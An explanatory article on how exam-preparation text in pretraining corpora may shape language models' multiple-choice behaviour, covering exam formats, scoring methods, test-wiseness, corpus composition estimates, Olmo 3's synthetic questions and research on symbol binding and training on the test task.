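# What language models absorb from test-preparation text in their pretraining data

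## Exam preparation text and how language models are trained

Test-preparation text is writing meant to help people pass an exam, such as past papers, question banks, answer keys, worked explanations and advice on exam tactics. Exam boards, schools, coaching firms and students publish a great deal of it, much of it on open web pages. Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from huge collections of text gathered largely from the web, and these collections include exam material.

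Exam preparation text teaches test-taking habits as well as subjects. A page of worked questions on contract law explains some contract law, but it also shows how people choose from listed options, rule out unlikely ones and guess when they don't know the answer. A model that picked up those habits could score higher on a multiple-choice test than its knowledge warrants. It might also guess in conversations where "I don't know" would be more useful. It is hard to establish whether exam text causes these habits, because later training and the scoring of tests can reward the same behaviour.

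### The stages of training

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a passage. The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token a little more probable. This lowers the loss, which is −log p(next token | all earlier tokens), averaged over the whole collection of text. With natural logarithms, the loss is 1.39 for a token the model gave a probability of 0.25, and about 0.11 for one it gave 0.9. Learning any regularity that helps predict the next token lowers the loss, whether it is a fact about the world or a quirk of how people lay out exam papers.

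Many recent models then go through midtraining, a shorter stage of the same kind of prediction on selected and often synthetic text, which developers use to improve particular abilities such as mathematics. At this stage the model is a base model, which continues text and has no settled role as an assistant. Post-training then trains it to act as one. In instruction tuning, the model imitates example answers to requests. In preference training, it learns to produce the replies that people or other models rate more highly. In reinforcement learning, it generates answers and a scoring program rewards the good ones.

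Exam questions can enter at any of these points. Multiple-choice questions suit reinforcement learning especially well because a program can check the chosen letter against an answer key. An exam-like habit in a finished assistant could therefore have come from any of these points, and base models show more clearly what the earlier text taught.

### What each kind of text could teach

The plainest kind is a past paper with its key. An invented item:

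> 14. Which planet in the solar system has the shortest year?
> A. Venus  B. Mercury  C. Mars  D. Neptune
> Answer: B

When the model predicts the token after "Answer:", only four of the tens of thousands of tokens in its vocabulary are plausible. A model that has learned this can reduce its loss on that token to about 1.39, the loss from guessing evenly among four letters, without knowing any astronomy. To reduce the loss further, it needs either knowledge of Mercury or some clue in the options that tends to go with right answers.

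The position of the answers also affects what a model can learn from them. New Oriental's *2024年全国硕士研究生入学统一考试数学(三)试题*, a Chinese coaching firm's copy of the 2024 postgraduate entrance paper in mathematics, prints each answer under its question. Other booklets list the answers at the back, in the form "14. B, 15. D". If the questions lie outside the stretch of text the model can process at once, it can learn little from such a list except how often each letter occurs. The postgraduate paper also opens its multiple-choice section with the statement that exactly one of the four options is right. Text like this gives a model many examples of choosing an option and few of rejecting them all.

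Worked explanations go further, because they spell out why each distractor (wrong option) is wrong:

> B is correct: Mercury orbits the Sun in 88 days. Venus takes 225. Candidates often choose C because they remember Mars as a near neighbour, but its year lasts 687 days. You can eliminate D immediately because Neptune is the farthest planet.

A model that learns to predict this passage has learned some orbital periods. It has also had practice in going through the options one by one, discarding the wrong ones, and keeping what is left.

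Then there is tactical advice, with no subject matter in it at all:

> Never leave a blank. Cross out what you know is wrong, distrust "always" and "never", and if two options remain, take the longer one.

LibreTexts' *Test-Taking Strategy Specifics*, from a free textbook site, tells students to be wary of absolute words, to treat ungrammatical options as usually wrong, and to choose B or C if they must guess blindly. It supports the last tip with a finding that people who write isolated four-option questions put the right answer in one of the two middle positions about 70% of the time. Such advice may not affect a model much, because a model could learn to recite the rule without following it. Answer keys may have more effect, since a model could learn any real surplus of Bs and Cs from thousands of answers even if it never saw the tip.

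Some coaching covers essays rather than multiple choice. After the June 2025 sitting of an English exam in China, New Oriental (2025) published an outline for an essay on relying too much on AI. The outline gives the background, argues from three angles, and ends with a remedy. A model could learn this structure as easily as it learns a column of multiple-choice answers.

### The four exams

The SAT is a US admissions test run by College Board, a non-profit organisation. Its main purpose is to assess readiness for college and careers, according to College Board's *Format, Content, and Scoring*. College Board's *As the SAT Turns 100* (2026) reports that more than 1.95 million students in the high school class of 2026 took the test. It has 54 reading and writing questions, all multiple choice, and 44 mathematics questions, some of which require students to enter their own answers, according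 to College Board's *2025-26 SAT School Day Student Guide* (2026). The testing app includes an "option eliminator" for crossing out answers.

Until 2016, the SAT deducted a quarter of a point for a wrong multiple-choice answer and nothing for a blank, so a blind guess among five options was worth zero on average. Inside Higher Ed described the "strategy games" that followed, in which students worked out how many options they had to eliminate before a guess was worthwhile. College Board (2014) announced that the redesigned exam of spring 2016 would drop the deduction, and encouraged students to pick the best answer to every question. Wrong answers and blanks still both earn nothing. The LibreTexts page, however, still describes the quarter-point penalty as current, so a model's web training data can include both "leave it blank" and "always guess" as advice for the same exam.

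Law graduates in the United States take the bar exam to qualify for practice. The older version, the Uniform Bar Examination, takes 12 hours over two days. Half the score comes from 200 multiple-choice questions, with no penalty for wrong answers, and the rest comes from essays and practical tasks. The National Conference of Bar Examiners' *NextGen UBE Blueprint* (2025) set the first sitting of the replacement exam for 28 and 29 July 2026. Above the Law (2025) reported that nearly 40 states had signed up by June 2025. The two exams will overlap until 2028, when Kaplan, a coaching company, lists the last sitting of the old one.

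NextGen takes nine hours. Its 120 standalone multiple-choice questions count for 49% of the score, and 20 of them are unscored trial items that candidates cannot tell from the rest. Sets of questions about a shared scenario count for 21% and longer practical tasks for 30%. Both of those parts also include some multiple choice, so its total share is slightly above 49%. Most items require choosing one option out of four. Some require choosing two out of six and are worth up to two points, with partial credit. No item can score below zero, so here too guessing never scores worse than leaving an answer blank. NCBE's software has a strike-through tool for answer choices, similar to the SAT's.

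China's national university entrance exam, the gaokao, is far larger. China Policy's *2024 gaokao registration number reaches new high* (2024) put registrations that year at 13.42 million. All candidates take Chinese, mathematics and a foreign language. In the eight provinces that joined the reformed exam in 2025, they also take physics or history and two subjects from a list of four, under the "3+1+2" model (Xinhua, 2025). Drilling on past questions is common enough that examiners design papers to discourage it. In Huanqiu's *29个省份实行新高考 2025年高考命题有四大特点* (2025), an official of the national examinations authority said the 2025 papers aimed to reduce rote learning and "mechanical" question practice.

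The share of multiple choice varies by subject. In the new-curriculum mathematics paper used since 2024, it is 58 marks out of 150, from eight items with one right option and three with several. On those three, a candidate who selects every right option gets six marks and one who selects only some of them gets part of the marks, but a single wrong selection reduces the item's score to zero. If A and C are right, A alone earns three marks, A and C earn six, and A, B and C earn nothing. Of the rules in the four exams today, this comes closest to a guessing penalty, because a candidate who adds a doubtful option risks losing the marks for the right ones. A blank also earns zero, so there is still no reason to skip the item.

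The College English Test (CET) measures the English of Chinese university students at two levels, CET-4 and CET-6. Listening and reading count for 35% each, and writing and translation count for 15% each. The listening part is all multiple choice, while the reading part combines multiple choice with matching tasks and a passage that students complete from a word bank. Students lose no points for wrong answers.

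### Two ways of scoring a model

A base model only produces probabilities, whereas an exam candidate marks an answer directly. An evaluator therefore has to turn the probabilities into a choice, usually in one of two ways.

In letter scoring, evaluators show the model the question and all the labelled options, followed by something like "Answer:", and compare the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the next token. The most probable letter counts as the model's answer. With assistants, evaluators more often let the model write a reply and then find the letter in it. Either way, the model has to connect the content of an option to its label, and it can compare the options with one another.

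In cloze scoring, the evaluator gives the model the question without the answer options, then measures how probable each option is as a continuation, such as "Venus" or "Mercury" after a question about planets. This tends to favor short answers, because the probability of a phrase is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A six-token answer with a probability of 0.5 at each step has a total probability of about 0.016, so it scores lower than a one-token answer at 0.1, even though each of its tokens is more probable. Evaluators often correct for this by averaging the log-probabilities over the answer's tokens, which would reverse the result here.

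The choice of scoring method can change what a test measures. A model may know that Mercury has the shortest year and still do badly under letter scoring because it has not learned to use the answer labels. Under cloze scoring, it cannot reason by elimination. In their standard form, both methods pick the option with the highest score, so they always produce an answer, however evenly the model's probabilities are spread.

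### Test-wiseness

Long before language models existed, psychologists asked whether some people score well on tests partly because they are good at taking them. In the classic account, Millman, Bishop and Ebel (1965) defined test-wiseness as a person's "capacity to utilize the characteristics and formats of the test" or of the test situation to get a high score, as quoted by Nguyen (2003) in *Constructing a New Theoretical Framework for Test Wiseness*. They considered it logically independent of knowing the subject. Their outline, which Nguyen reprints, has six categories. The first four apply to any test, and the last two depend on who wrote the test and why.

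- Time use: work fast, mark the items you skip, come back to them.
- Error avoidance: read the directions and the question closely, check the answers.
- Guessing: always guess if only right answers count, and guess even under a penalty once you have eliminated enough options.
- Deductive reasoning: discard options you know are wrong, reject two options that imply each other, use information given away by other items.
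- Intent consideration: answer as the writer of the test meant, at the level of sophistication the writer expects.
- Cue use: notice that the writer makes right answers longer, qualifies them more carefully, or puts them in the middle.

Nguyen objects that the deductive strategies do require some knowledge of the subject, since a test-taker must know something about Neptune to rule it out. This matters for models too, because a model that finds the right answer by ruling out three distractors may have partial knowledge that most examiners would be content to reward, but the letter it gives looks the same as a lucky guess.

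Researchers also disagree about where test-wiseness comes from. Some think it is a by-product of badly written questions and that better questions would remove it. Others treat it as a lasting trait of the person, or as general ability combined with practice. Careful writing can remove cues such as length, but it cannot stop test-takers from eliminating options or guessing. People vary in how well they use the cues. *Assessing the Test-Wiseness of health science students* (1985) reports a pair of 24-item tests built around six devices, including option length and "umbrella" options that cover the others. The 39 entering medical students who took them averaged about 65%.

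Some cues to the right answer do not depend on exam text. Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim (2026), in *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options*, took three sets of factual questions and used the combined answer options, without the questions, to retrieve related Wikipedia passages. They assigned each passage to the option it most resembled and picked the option with the most passages. This beat random guessing by up to 9.0%, which suggests that people tend to write more about right answers than wrong ones. Prevalence did not reliably match how recognisable the terms were to people, so a human candidate may not be able to use this cue as well as a system trained on text. A model could learn the cue from an encyclopedia without seeing an exam paper, so test-preparation text may not explain every test-wise result.

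### Questions, format and tactics

Discussions of inflated test scores often confuse three effects of training data. One is contamination, which means that the actual test questions were in the data, with or without their answers. A contaminated model can answer "B" to item 14 because that item was in its training data, and its advantage should shrink when someone rewords the question or reorders the options.

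Training on the test task means training on data that resemble the test in form or content but don't contain its questions. From thousands of other items in the same layout, the model learns to answer with a letter and to match each letter to its option. This may not teach it any new astronomy, but it lets the model apply the astronomy it has already learned. The part of the gain that comes from layout should appear under letter scoring and mostly disappear under cloze scoring.

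A model that has absorbed test-taking tactics, or what Millman, Bishop and Ebel call test-wiseness, gains marks on new questions by exploiting their form. If it relies on cues in the answer options, it should beat chance even when the evaluator hides the question, and it should lose that advantage when the evaluator rewrites the wrong options to match the right answer in length and style.

How much each effect matters depends on what the score is used for. Contamination undermines almost any use, because the score then partly measures memory of the test. Format practice mainly distorts comparisons between models that had different amounts of it. Test-taking tactics make a score overstate knowledge, but they are less obviously unfair in a comparison with human candidates, many of whom took courses that teach the same tactics. A single page of past questions with explanations can teach a model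 specific test answers, the exam format, test-taking tactics and the subject itself, so finding that page in the training data does not show which of these the model learned from it.

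## How much exam text is in training corpora

Nobody appears to have measured how much test-preparation text a large training corpus contains. Researchers who survey web data sort pages by subject and document type, but their categories don't include exams or quizzes. Their figures do give rough limits on the share of test-preparation text and show how filtering changes it. Exact figures exist only for exam-style material that developers deliberately collected or generated, and they cover questions, not advice on how to answer them.

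### Web pages and books

Most pretraining text comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation's archive of public web pages. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) assigned each page in a cleaned 200-billion-token sample of the archive one of 24 topics and one of 24 formats. They used a large Llama model, made by Meta, to label example pages, then trained a much smaller classifier on those labels and ran it on the whole sample.

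None of the formats or topics is specific to exams. A past paper might be labelled as a Q&A forum page (0.8% of the text), an FAQ (0.4%), a tutorial (3.6%) or structured data (2.1%), depending on its layout and the site it came from. The topic "Education & Jobs" (5.5%) covers teaching, certification and academia, but educational pages about a particular subject are labelled with that subject. A physics exam paper therefore counts as Science & Technology (4.1%), while a page on how to register for the SAT counts as Education & Jobs. Because many past papers fall outside the 5.5%, it is not an upper limit for exam text, and it is too broad to use as an estimate because much of it is probably about schools, courses and job hunting.

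Hojel, Pust and colleagues (2025), in *Essential-Web v1.0*, labelled far more text, covering 23.6 billion English web pages, or 24 trillion tokens. Neither of their two lists of document types has a category for exams. One copies the formats of Wettig and colleagues, and the other has a single broad class for reference, encyclopedic and educational pages.

Their subject codes, which follow a library classification, do give a rough upper limit for mathematics. The classifier marked 116 million of the 23.6 billion pages, or about 0.5%, as mathematics. If the labels are right, pages made up of maths exam questions are at most 0.5% of the total. This limit does not cover maths questions on pages that are mainly about something else, such as a general aptitude test.

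Even a small share of a large corpus can be a lot of text. If one in every thousand pages in this corpus were exam material, and those pages were of average length, the corpus would contain 24 billion tokens of exam text.

Adding an "exam" label to these lists would not immediately show how much exam text a corpus contains, because rare categories are hard to count automatically. The format classifier of Wettig and colleagues agreed with the Llama model on 91.8% of the pages where the Llama model was confident. Suppose that exam pages make up 0.5% of a corpus, and that a classifier finds all of them but also wrongly flags 0.5% of the other pages. About half of the pages it flags would be mistakes, so anyone counting exam pages would need to check many pages by hand.

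Cleaning also changes which exam text reaches the model. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes this process for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that publishes its training data. The institute's programs delete lines with too many digits and discard pages with too few letters. Rules like these might remove a bare answer key such as "14. B, 15. D", but a worked explanation in full sentences should pass.

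Coaching sites often copy the same past papers. The Olmo team removed exact copies, then near-copies, then repeated passages of 500 bytes or more, which reduced the collection from 38.7 billion web pages to 9.7 billion. An exam paper hosted on fifty sites might therefore appear only once or a few times in the cleaned text, so the number of exam pages on the open web would be a poor guide to how much exam text a model is trained on.

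Past papers and commercial test guides also circulate as PDFs and books. Olmo 3's pretraining data include 805 billion tokens, 13.6% of the total, from PDFs collected in a crawl focused on academic sites and paper repositories. The team sorted these PDFs by topic, using the same 24 topics as for web pages, so the number of exam papers among them is unknown. Book collections seem to have no published exam share either.

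### Chinese corpora

Chinese training data may contain more exam text, given the scale of the gaokao and the industry around it, but the most recent large audit does not test this. In *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) searched 11 open Chinese corpora and six yearly snapshots of Chinese pages in Common Crawl for spam. They sampled each corpus, built a vocabulary of the sample's frequent character strings, and sorted the strings of three or more Chinese characters into six categories. Five are adult content, gambling, gaming, online video and anomalous phrases, and the sixth, "normal content", covers everything else, including exam text.

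The audit gives an idea of how much cleaning can concentrate the remaining text. In the 2023 snapshot of Common Crawl, 62.9% of the strings, weighted by frequency, fell into the five unwanted categories, leaving 37.1% for normal content. In WanJuan, a cleaned corpus released the same year, the unwanted share was 0.75%. If cleaning removed only the unwanted text, the share of every other kind of page would grow by a factor of about 2.7. This is a loose estimate, because the audit covers only longer strings and WanJuan also draws on sources outside the web. Still, it suggests that exam text could make up a much smaller share of a raw Chinese crawl than of the data developers use.

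The same method could give a rough estimate of how much exam text a corpus contains. Strings such as 选择题 ("multiple-choice question") are long enough for it to detect, but someone would have to add a category for them. It would probably detect the headings on exam papers better than the questions under them.

The WanJuan corpus deliberately includes exam questions. He, Jin and colleagues (2023) report in *WanJuan* that its text comes from web pages, encyclopedias, books, patents, textbooks and exam questions, and amounts to more than a terabyte, with over 600 million documents. It is the only one of the 11 corpora in the audit that Zhang and colleagues describe as including exam questions. They also report that it was used to train InternLM, a model family from Shanghai AI Laboratory, which later built the gaokao-trained model WQX. InternLM's developers therefore chose to include exam questions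 rather than just picking them up in a crawl.

Another Chinese collection is easier to count but is used at a later stage of training. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2023) released 63,532 exam items in *Chinese Open Instruction Generalist* (COIG). They come mainly from the gaokao, middle-school entrance exams and the civil service exam. Each item has six fields: an instruction, any background passage, the question, the answer, an explanation and the subject. Few items cover mathematics, physics or chemistry, because their symbols were hard to annotate.

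COIG is instruction data, so its size doesn't show how much of a pretraining corpus is exam text. Its exam set is also small. Even at 500 tokens per item, it would total about 32 million tokens. The worked explanations may still make each item more instructive than a bare answer key.

### Filters for educational pages

Developers usually score the pages in a web crawl for quality and train only on those with the highest scores. Two widely used scoring programs give higher scores to pages with features that many exam pages have. FineWeb-Edu's program scores a page for educational value and was trained to reproduce ratings that a Llama model gave to example pages. DCLM's program scores a page by how closely it resembles a reference collection made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4.

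Wettig and colleagues applied each program to their 200-billion-token sample, kept about 30 billion of the top-scoring tokens, and measured how the mix changed.

| Type of page | Before filtering | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education & Jobs (topic) | 5.5% | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| Science & Technology (topic) | 4.1% | 15.8% | 8.4% |
| Tutorial (format) | 3.6% | 6.7% | 5.1% |
| Q&A forum (format) | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
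| FAQ (format) | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.9% |

The effect on exam text depends on which topic category the exam pages fall into. If FineWeb-Edu's filter kept science exam papers at the same rate as other science pages, their share would rise nearly fourfold. The share of exam pages classed as Education & Jobs would rise much less, and under DCLM it would fall. It is an open question whether exam pages pass at the same rate as other pages in their category. A worked explanation looks like good teaching material, but a page of disconnected questions might score badly.

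Some developers choose the mix of pages in a corpus to raise benchmark scores. A common target is MMLU, a set of four-option questions in 57 subjects. Wettig and colleagues trained 512 very small models on different mixtures and used the results to predict which mixture would make the right answers to MMLU questions most probable. The recommended mixture raised the share of Science & Technology pages from 4.1% to 26.3% and Q&A forums from 0.8% to 2.4%, and cut Education & Jobs slightly, to 4.4%. A developer can therefore tailor a corpus to an exam-style test without deliberately selecting any exam pages. Most of the shift was towards subject matter, but the categories are too broad to show whether the mixture also contained more exam pages.

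For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues combined both approaches. They chose the mix of topics by training small models and testing them on a range of benchmarks. Within each topic, they discarded the 40% of web text that their quality classifier scored lowest and repeated the best text up to seven times. They trained the classifier largely on question-and-answer conversations as examples of good text, so a clearly explained exam question might score highly. If it reached the top few per cent, it could appear seven times in the training data, even though the team had earlier removed copies of it from other sites.

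### Olmo 3's synthetic questions

The clearest measurement of exam-style text in a modern training corpus covers questions written by a model. Ettinger and colleagues kept structured question-and-answer datasets out of pretraining, which used about 5.9 trillion tokens, because such datasets are usually too small to matter at that scale and have an outsized effect on benchmark scores, which makes it harder to judge the other data. The exclusion did not remove exam questions from ordinary web pages.

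The team saved the question data for midtraining, which used 100 billion tokens. The largest question set there is Reddit-to-Flashcards. To build it, the team picked Reddit forums on academic subjects, paired posts with comments, and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rewrite each pair as multiple-choice questions with answers, using seven task formats for variety. This produced 21.6 billion tokens, of which 5.9 billion went into the final mix.

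The 5.9 billion tokens are spread over 101 million documents, an average of about 58 tokens each, which is roughly one brief question with its options. The set makes up 5.9% of the midtraining tokens but about 43% of the documents. It is only about one token in a thousand across pretraining and midtraining together, but it appears near the end of that training, when models memorise most strongly according to earlier findings the team cites.

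Before adding the flashcard set, the team tested it in a short training run. They mixed 5 billion tokens of flashcards with 5 billion tokens of web text and compared this run with one on 10 billion tokens of web text alone.

| Test | Web text only | Half flashcards |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 55.6 | 58.8 |
| ARC (school science, multiple choice) | 78.1 | 80.7 |
| GenQA (written answers) | 53.4 | 52.5 |
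| GSM8K (maths word problems) | 22.4 | 21.2 |
| Minerva (harder maths) | 6.1 | 4.5 |

Scores rose by about three points on the multiple-choice tests and fell slightly on those where the model had to write its own answer. That pattern fits practice with the format, which can raise multiple-choice scores without adding knowledge. The trial cannot confirm this explanation, because the flashcards differ from web text in both content and layout. GenQA also includes reading comprehension, where the passage contains the answer and extra facts would help little. A comparison with the same Reddit material rewritten as plain prose would better separate the effects of format and content.

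The three points also don't carry over directly to the finished model, because the flashcards were half of the trial's data but only about a seventeenth of the final mix, alongside mathematics, code and other question sets.

Larger trials, each on 100 billion tokens, gave different results for question data as a whole. Ettinger and colleagues tried a mix with extra mathematics, code and reasoning but no question-and-answer or instruction data. It scored 69.6 on multiple-choice tests outside science and mathematics, against 77.4 for the final mix, and 65.9 on written answers, against 73.1. The losses are similar, so practice with the multiple-choice format is unlikely to explain all of the benefit. A mix with more web, question and instruction data than the final one, but no mathematics or code, scored 78.1 and 72.5, so adding more made little difference.

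Besides the flashcards, Olmo 3's midtraining data includes two other synthetic question sets, one with 3 billion tokens of reading-comprehension questions and one with 5 billion tokens of varied question-and-answer pairs. Together the three sets make up 13.9% of the mix, though not all of that text is multiple choice.

The team also directly imitated MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. For each of its 7,500 training problems, they generated 100 similar ones, then wrote solutions in code and in conversation. In a short run that mixed this material equally with web text, the MATH score rose 13.2 points from its level before the run. This is plainly training on the test task, although hundreds of thousands of similar problems may also teach some mathematics.

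Question collections can contaminate training data with benchmark questions. When the team searched the midtraining data for such questions, they found complete validation or test sets inside existing collections and removed the matches. They focused the search on midtraining and the stage after it, so it does not rule out benchmark questions on the web pages used in pretraining.

### Advice on exam tactics

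The exact figures so far cover only questions and explanations. There is no count of advice such as "never leave a blank", and the available categories allow only a crude guess. A page of exam tips would probably count as Education & Jobs by topic and as a tutorial or a list article by format. Wettig and colleagues found that topic and format are close to independent overall, so multiplying their shares gives a rough size for each combination. The result is about 0.2% of the text for tutorials (5.5% × 3.6%) and about 0.17% for list articles (5.5% × 3.1%).

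Exam tactics can make up only part of that combined 0.37%, which also includes guides to teaching, careers and university applications. The total amount of advice on exam tactics could exceed that figure, because students also advise each other in blogs and comment sections, and test guides mix tips with practice questions. Still, pretraining data probably contains far more exam questions than advice on how to approach them. If a model has learned to guess or eliminate answers by training on exam text, examples are a more plausible source than advice.

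Olmo 3's midtraining data include a little material on problem-solving strategy. Ettinger and colleagues had OpenAI models write reasoning about how to choose a technique, judge a problem's difficulty, recover from an error and work backwards from an answer. The mathematical part is 381 million tokens, or 0.38% of the mix. It overlaps with what a good maths tutor teaches before an exam, but it covers how to solve problems rather than how to exploit a test's format.

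### Undisclosed training data

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not disclose the full make-up of the data used to train their leading models, so the share of exam text in it is unknown. Hojel and colleagues note that developers of open-weight models rarely disclose the composition of their datasets either.

Olmo 3 is a useful example, but a weak basis for estimating how much exam text other developers use. Its developers thought it worthwhile to generate billions of tokens of multiple-choice questions, and others who report MMLU scores have a similar incentive. Those others may have used much more exam material, or much less, or put most of it into post-training, where a survey of pretraining corpora would miss it.

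## How models learn the multiple-choice format

To answer a multiple-choice question by letter, a model has to identify the correct option, find the letter attached to it, and make that letter the most probable next token. Only the first step draws on knowledge of the subject. Training on exam-style text, such as Olmo 3's synthetic questions, could raise scores by improving the other two.

### Tying an option to its letter

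Researchers use the term "symbol binding" for matching an answer option to its label. Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) tested it in *Answer, Assemble, Ace* with questions that need no outside knowledge. Each question states the colour of something, such as corn being yellow, then asks for that colour and lists four choices labelled A to D. When the team left out the choices and let the models write the colour, every model answered every question correctly. Failures on the lettered version therefore came from the multiple-choice format.

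The team put the right answer in each of the four positions in turn, so that a model that always chose A would score 25%. They also repeated the test with the labels 1 to 4 and with Q, Z, R and X. Many models were perfect or nearly perfect on the colour questions but far from perfect on MMLU and on HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. Those models could use the letters, so their mistakes on the harder tests came from difficulty with the content.

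Other models lack the skill. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) scored three sizes of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla on MMLU, once by the answer's letter and once by its text. A model's size is its number of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts.

| Parameters | Scored by letter | Scored by answer text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 27% |
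| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

The 7-billion-parameter model had learned some answers that it could not give as letters. On a second test, which only required matching a fragment of text to one of four options, both smaller models again scored at chance. Their loss equalled that of guessing evenly among four letters, so they had learned to predict A, B, C or D, but not how to choose among them.

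Lieberum and colleagues suggest that only the largest model had the skill because multiple-choice questions are rare in the training data, not because the task is hard for a neural network. If that is right, smaller models should learn it quickly when trained on more of these questions. Later fine-tuning experiments support this prediction.

### The parts of a model that pick the letter

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, components that copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. Both teams used activation patching to look for the heads that affect the model's answer. They ran the model on two prompts with different right answers, say A and B, and copied one component's output from the B run into the A run. If the model then became more likely to answer B, that component carried information about the choice.

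Chinchilla's largest version has 5,120 attention heads. Lieberum and colleagues found that 32 of them, together with 13 components of another type, accounted for 80% of the direct effect favouring the right letter. Two groups of heads are central to choosing the letter. "Content gatherers" carry information from the text of the right option to the end of the prompt, where the answer has to appear. "Correct letter" heads use that information to look up the matching label and raise its probability.

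The lookup is necessary because exam papers put the label "(C)" before the text of option C. Each token in these models can draw only on what precedes it, so the label's token holds no information about the option it introduces. The model most likely selects an option first and then finds its label by the option's place in the list. The team tested some parts of this explanation and left others as hypotheses.

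These heads are partly specific to A, B, C and D. Lieberum and colleagues extracted a simplified version of the lookup from ordinary questions. When they relabelled the options with random capitals, this version recovered only a third to a half of the lost performance. With the labels 1 to 4, Chinchilla could hardly do the task. The heads seem to combine a general representation of "third item in a list" with something tied to the usual letters.

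Wiegreffe and colleagues found a similar pattern in a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model. They traced the choice of letter mainly to layer 24 of 32, and within it to a single attention head. The same layer played this role for both the colour questions and HellaSwag, so the model appears to use one mechanism whatever the subject. When the options were labelled Q, Z, R and X, the model's middle layers first gave some probability to A, B, C and D, which were not in the prompt. The model then switched abruptly to the correct labels at layer 29. A small Qwen model from Alibaba did the same. The models must have learned this default from training text that labels options A to D. Exam papers are an obvious source, but the Olmo model had also been instruction-tuned, which could have taught or strengthened it.

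Post-training isn't necessary for the basic skill, though. Wiegreffe and colleagues also tested saved copies of the Olmo base model from different points in pretraining. Between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps, its accuracy on the colour questions rose from near chance to near 100%, while it still did poorly on harder tests. The margin between the right letter and the others kept growing long afterwards. Predicting ordinary pretraining text was therefore enough to teach the model the skill, but the timing doesn't show which pages taught it.

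### Newer and older models at equal compute

Comparisons between models will be misleading if the models have had different amounts of this practice. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, measured the effect across 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They split the models at November 2023. From about then, developers began to report adding instruction data to pretraining, rewriting web text as questions and answers, or choosing the data mix by its effect on benchmark scores.

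Newer models often had more computing power behind them, so the team had to separate that advantage from the effect of the date. They fitted this equation to the scores:

A = α max(0, log C − c_e) + θN + r

A is the model's accuracy, and C is its pretraining compute, estimated as six arithmetic operations per parameter per training token. A model with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens therefore has a C of 8.4 × 10²² operations. c_e is the logarithm of the compute at which scores begin to rise above chance, and α is the rate at which accuracy rises with log C after that. N is 1 for a model trained after November 2023 and 0 for an older one, and θ is how much more accurate newer models are, on average, than older ones with the same compute. r is the accuracy of random guessing, which is 0.25 with four options.

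On MMLU, θ was 0.073, a lead of 7.3 percentage points. On GSM8K, a test of maths word problems, the lead was 19.1 points. The equation accounted for 94% of the variation in MMLU scores.

The team then fine-tuned every model, training it further on a small, specialised dataset. For MMLU, they used three passes through about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, some 30 million tokens. The gap shrank to half a point, with the newer models now behind, and was no longer statistically significant. When the team gave the newer models the best of five training settings and left the older models' settings unchanged, the newer models finished half a point ahead.

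Older models gained far more from the fine-tuning than newer ones, and some rose from chance by more than ten points. This removed the newer models' advantage, but models with more compute still scored higher, and compute now explained almost all the variation in scores.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also reproduced the gap by fine-tuning copies of the older models for a single pass and comparing them with the originals. The copies scored 8.6 points higher on MMLU, a slightly larger lead than the newer models had. After further fine-tuning of both groups, the lead fell to 0.6 points. They also trained a classifier to distinguish groups of models using only compute and MMLU score. It distinguished newer from older models 64.6% of the time, but newer models from fine-tuned older ones only 52.2% of the time, barely better than chance.

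These results show that practice alone can produce the gap, but they are weaker evidence that it did, because most developers of the newer models have not published their training data. The adjustment also assumes that after 100,000 questions, any earlier practice no longer matters. The newer models' small gains are consistent with that assumption.

### The same questions with and without letters

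The 7.3 points could also have come from better knowledge or from contamination, since newer models had more opportunity to train on leaked MMLU questions. To test this, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used HellaSwag and the school science test ARC. Evaluators usually score both by the cloze method. The team scored all 56 models that way, then presented the same questions in MMLU's lettered layout, and finally repeated the lettered test after fine-tuning.

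| Test | Gap under cloze scoring | Gap under letter scoring | Letter scoring after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 0.1 points | 12.0 points | 1.4 points |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 points | 11.4 points | 0.9 points |
| MMLU | 0.8 points | 7.3 points | 0.5 points |

A model that had memorised ARC's answers or knew more science should find the correct answers' wording more probable, which would raise its cloze score too. The cloze scores in the first column show no such advantage for the newer models. They score higher than the older models only when the prompt includes the options and their letters, even though the questions are the same.

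This is strong evidence against contamination as the main explanation, but weaker evidence of exactly what the newer models had learned. Letter scoring requires symbol binding, but it also lets models eliminate options and use cues such as option length, and practice on exam questions could make them better at both. The 12 points on ARC therefore reflect the combined effect of everything that a visible list of options makes possible.

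Cloze scores rise steadily with compute, and more smoothly than letter scores do, so cloze scoring can detect differences between models.

### Chinese school exams in the practice set

The 100,000 practice questions almost certainly include a lot of real exam text. *RACE* (Lai, Xie and colleagues, 2017) contains 97,687 reading questions from English exams that teachers in China wrote for pupils aged 12 to 18. Each question has four options and one right answer, and 87,866 of the questions are in the training set.

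The inference is based on the sizes of the datasets and the format of their questions. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues describe their practice set as the training questions of other multiple-choice benchmarks, mostly with four options. *Paraphrasing in Affirmative Terms Improves Negation Understanding* (2024) lists the sizes of many such collections in a table. Among the four-option sets listed, RACE has 87,866 questions, while OpenBookQA has 4,957, ARC has 2,590 and MCTest has 1,480. The practice set also averages about 300 tokens per question, which suggests that most questions come with a reading passage.

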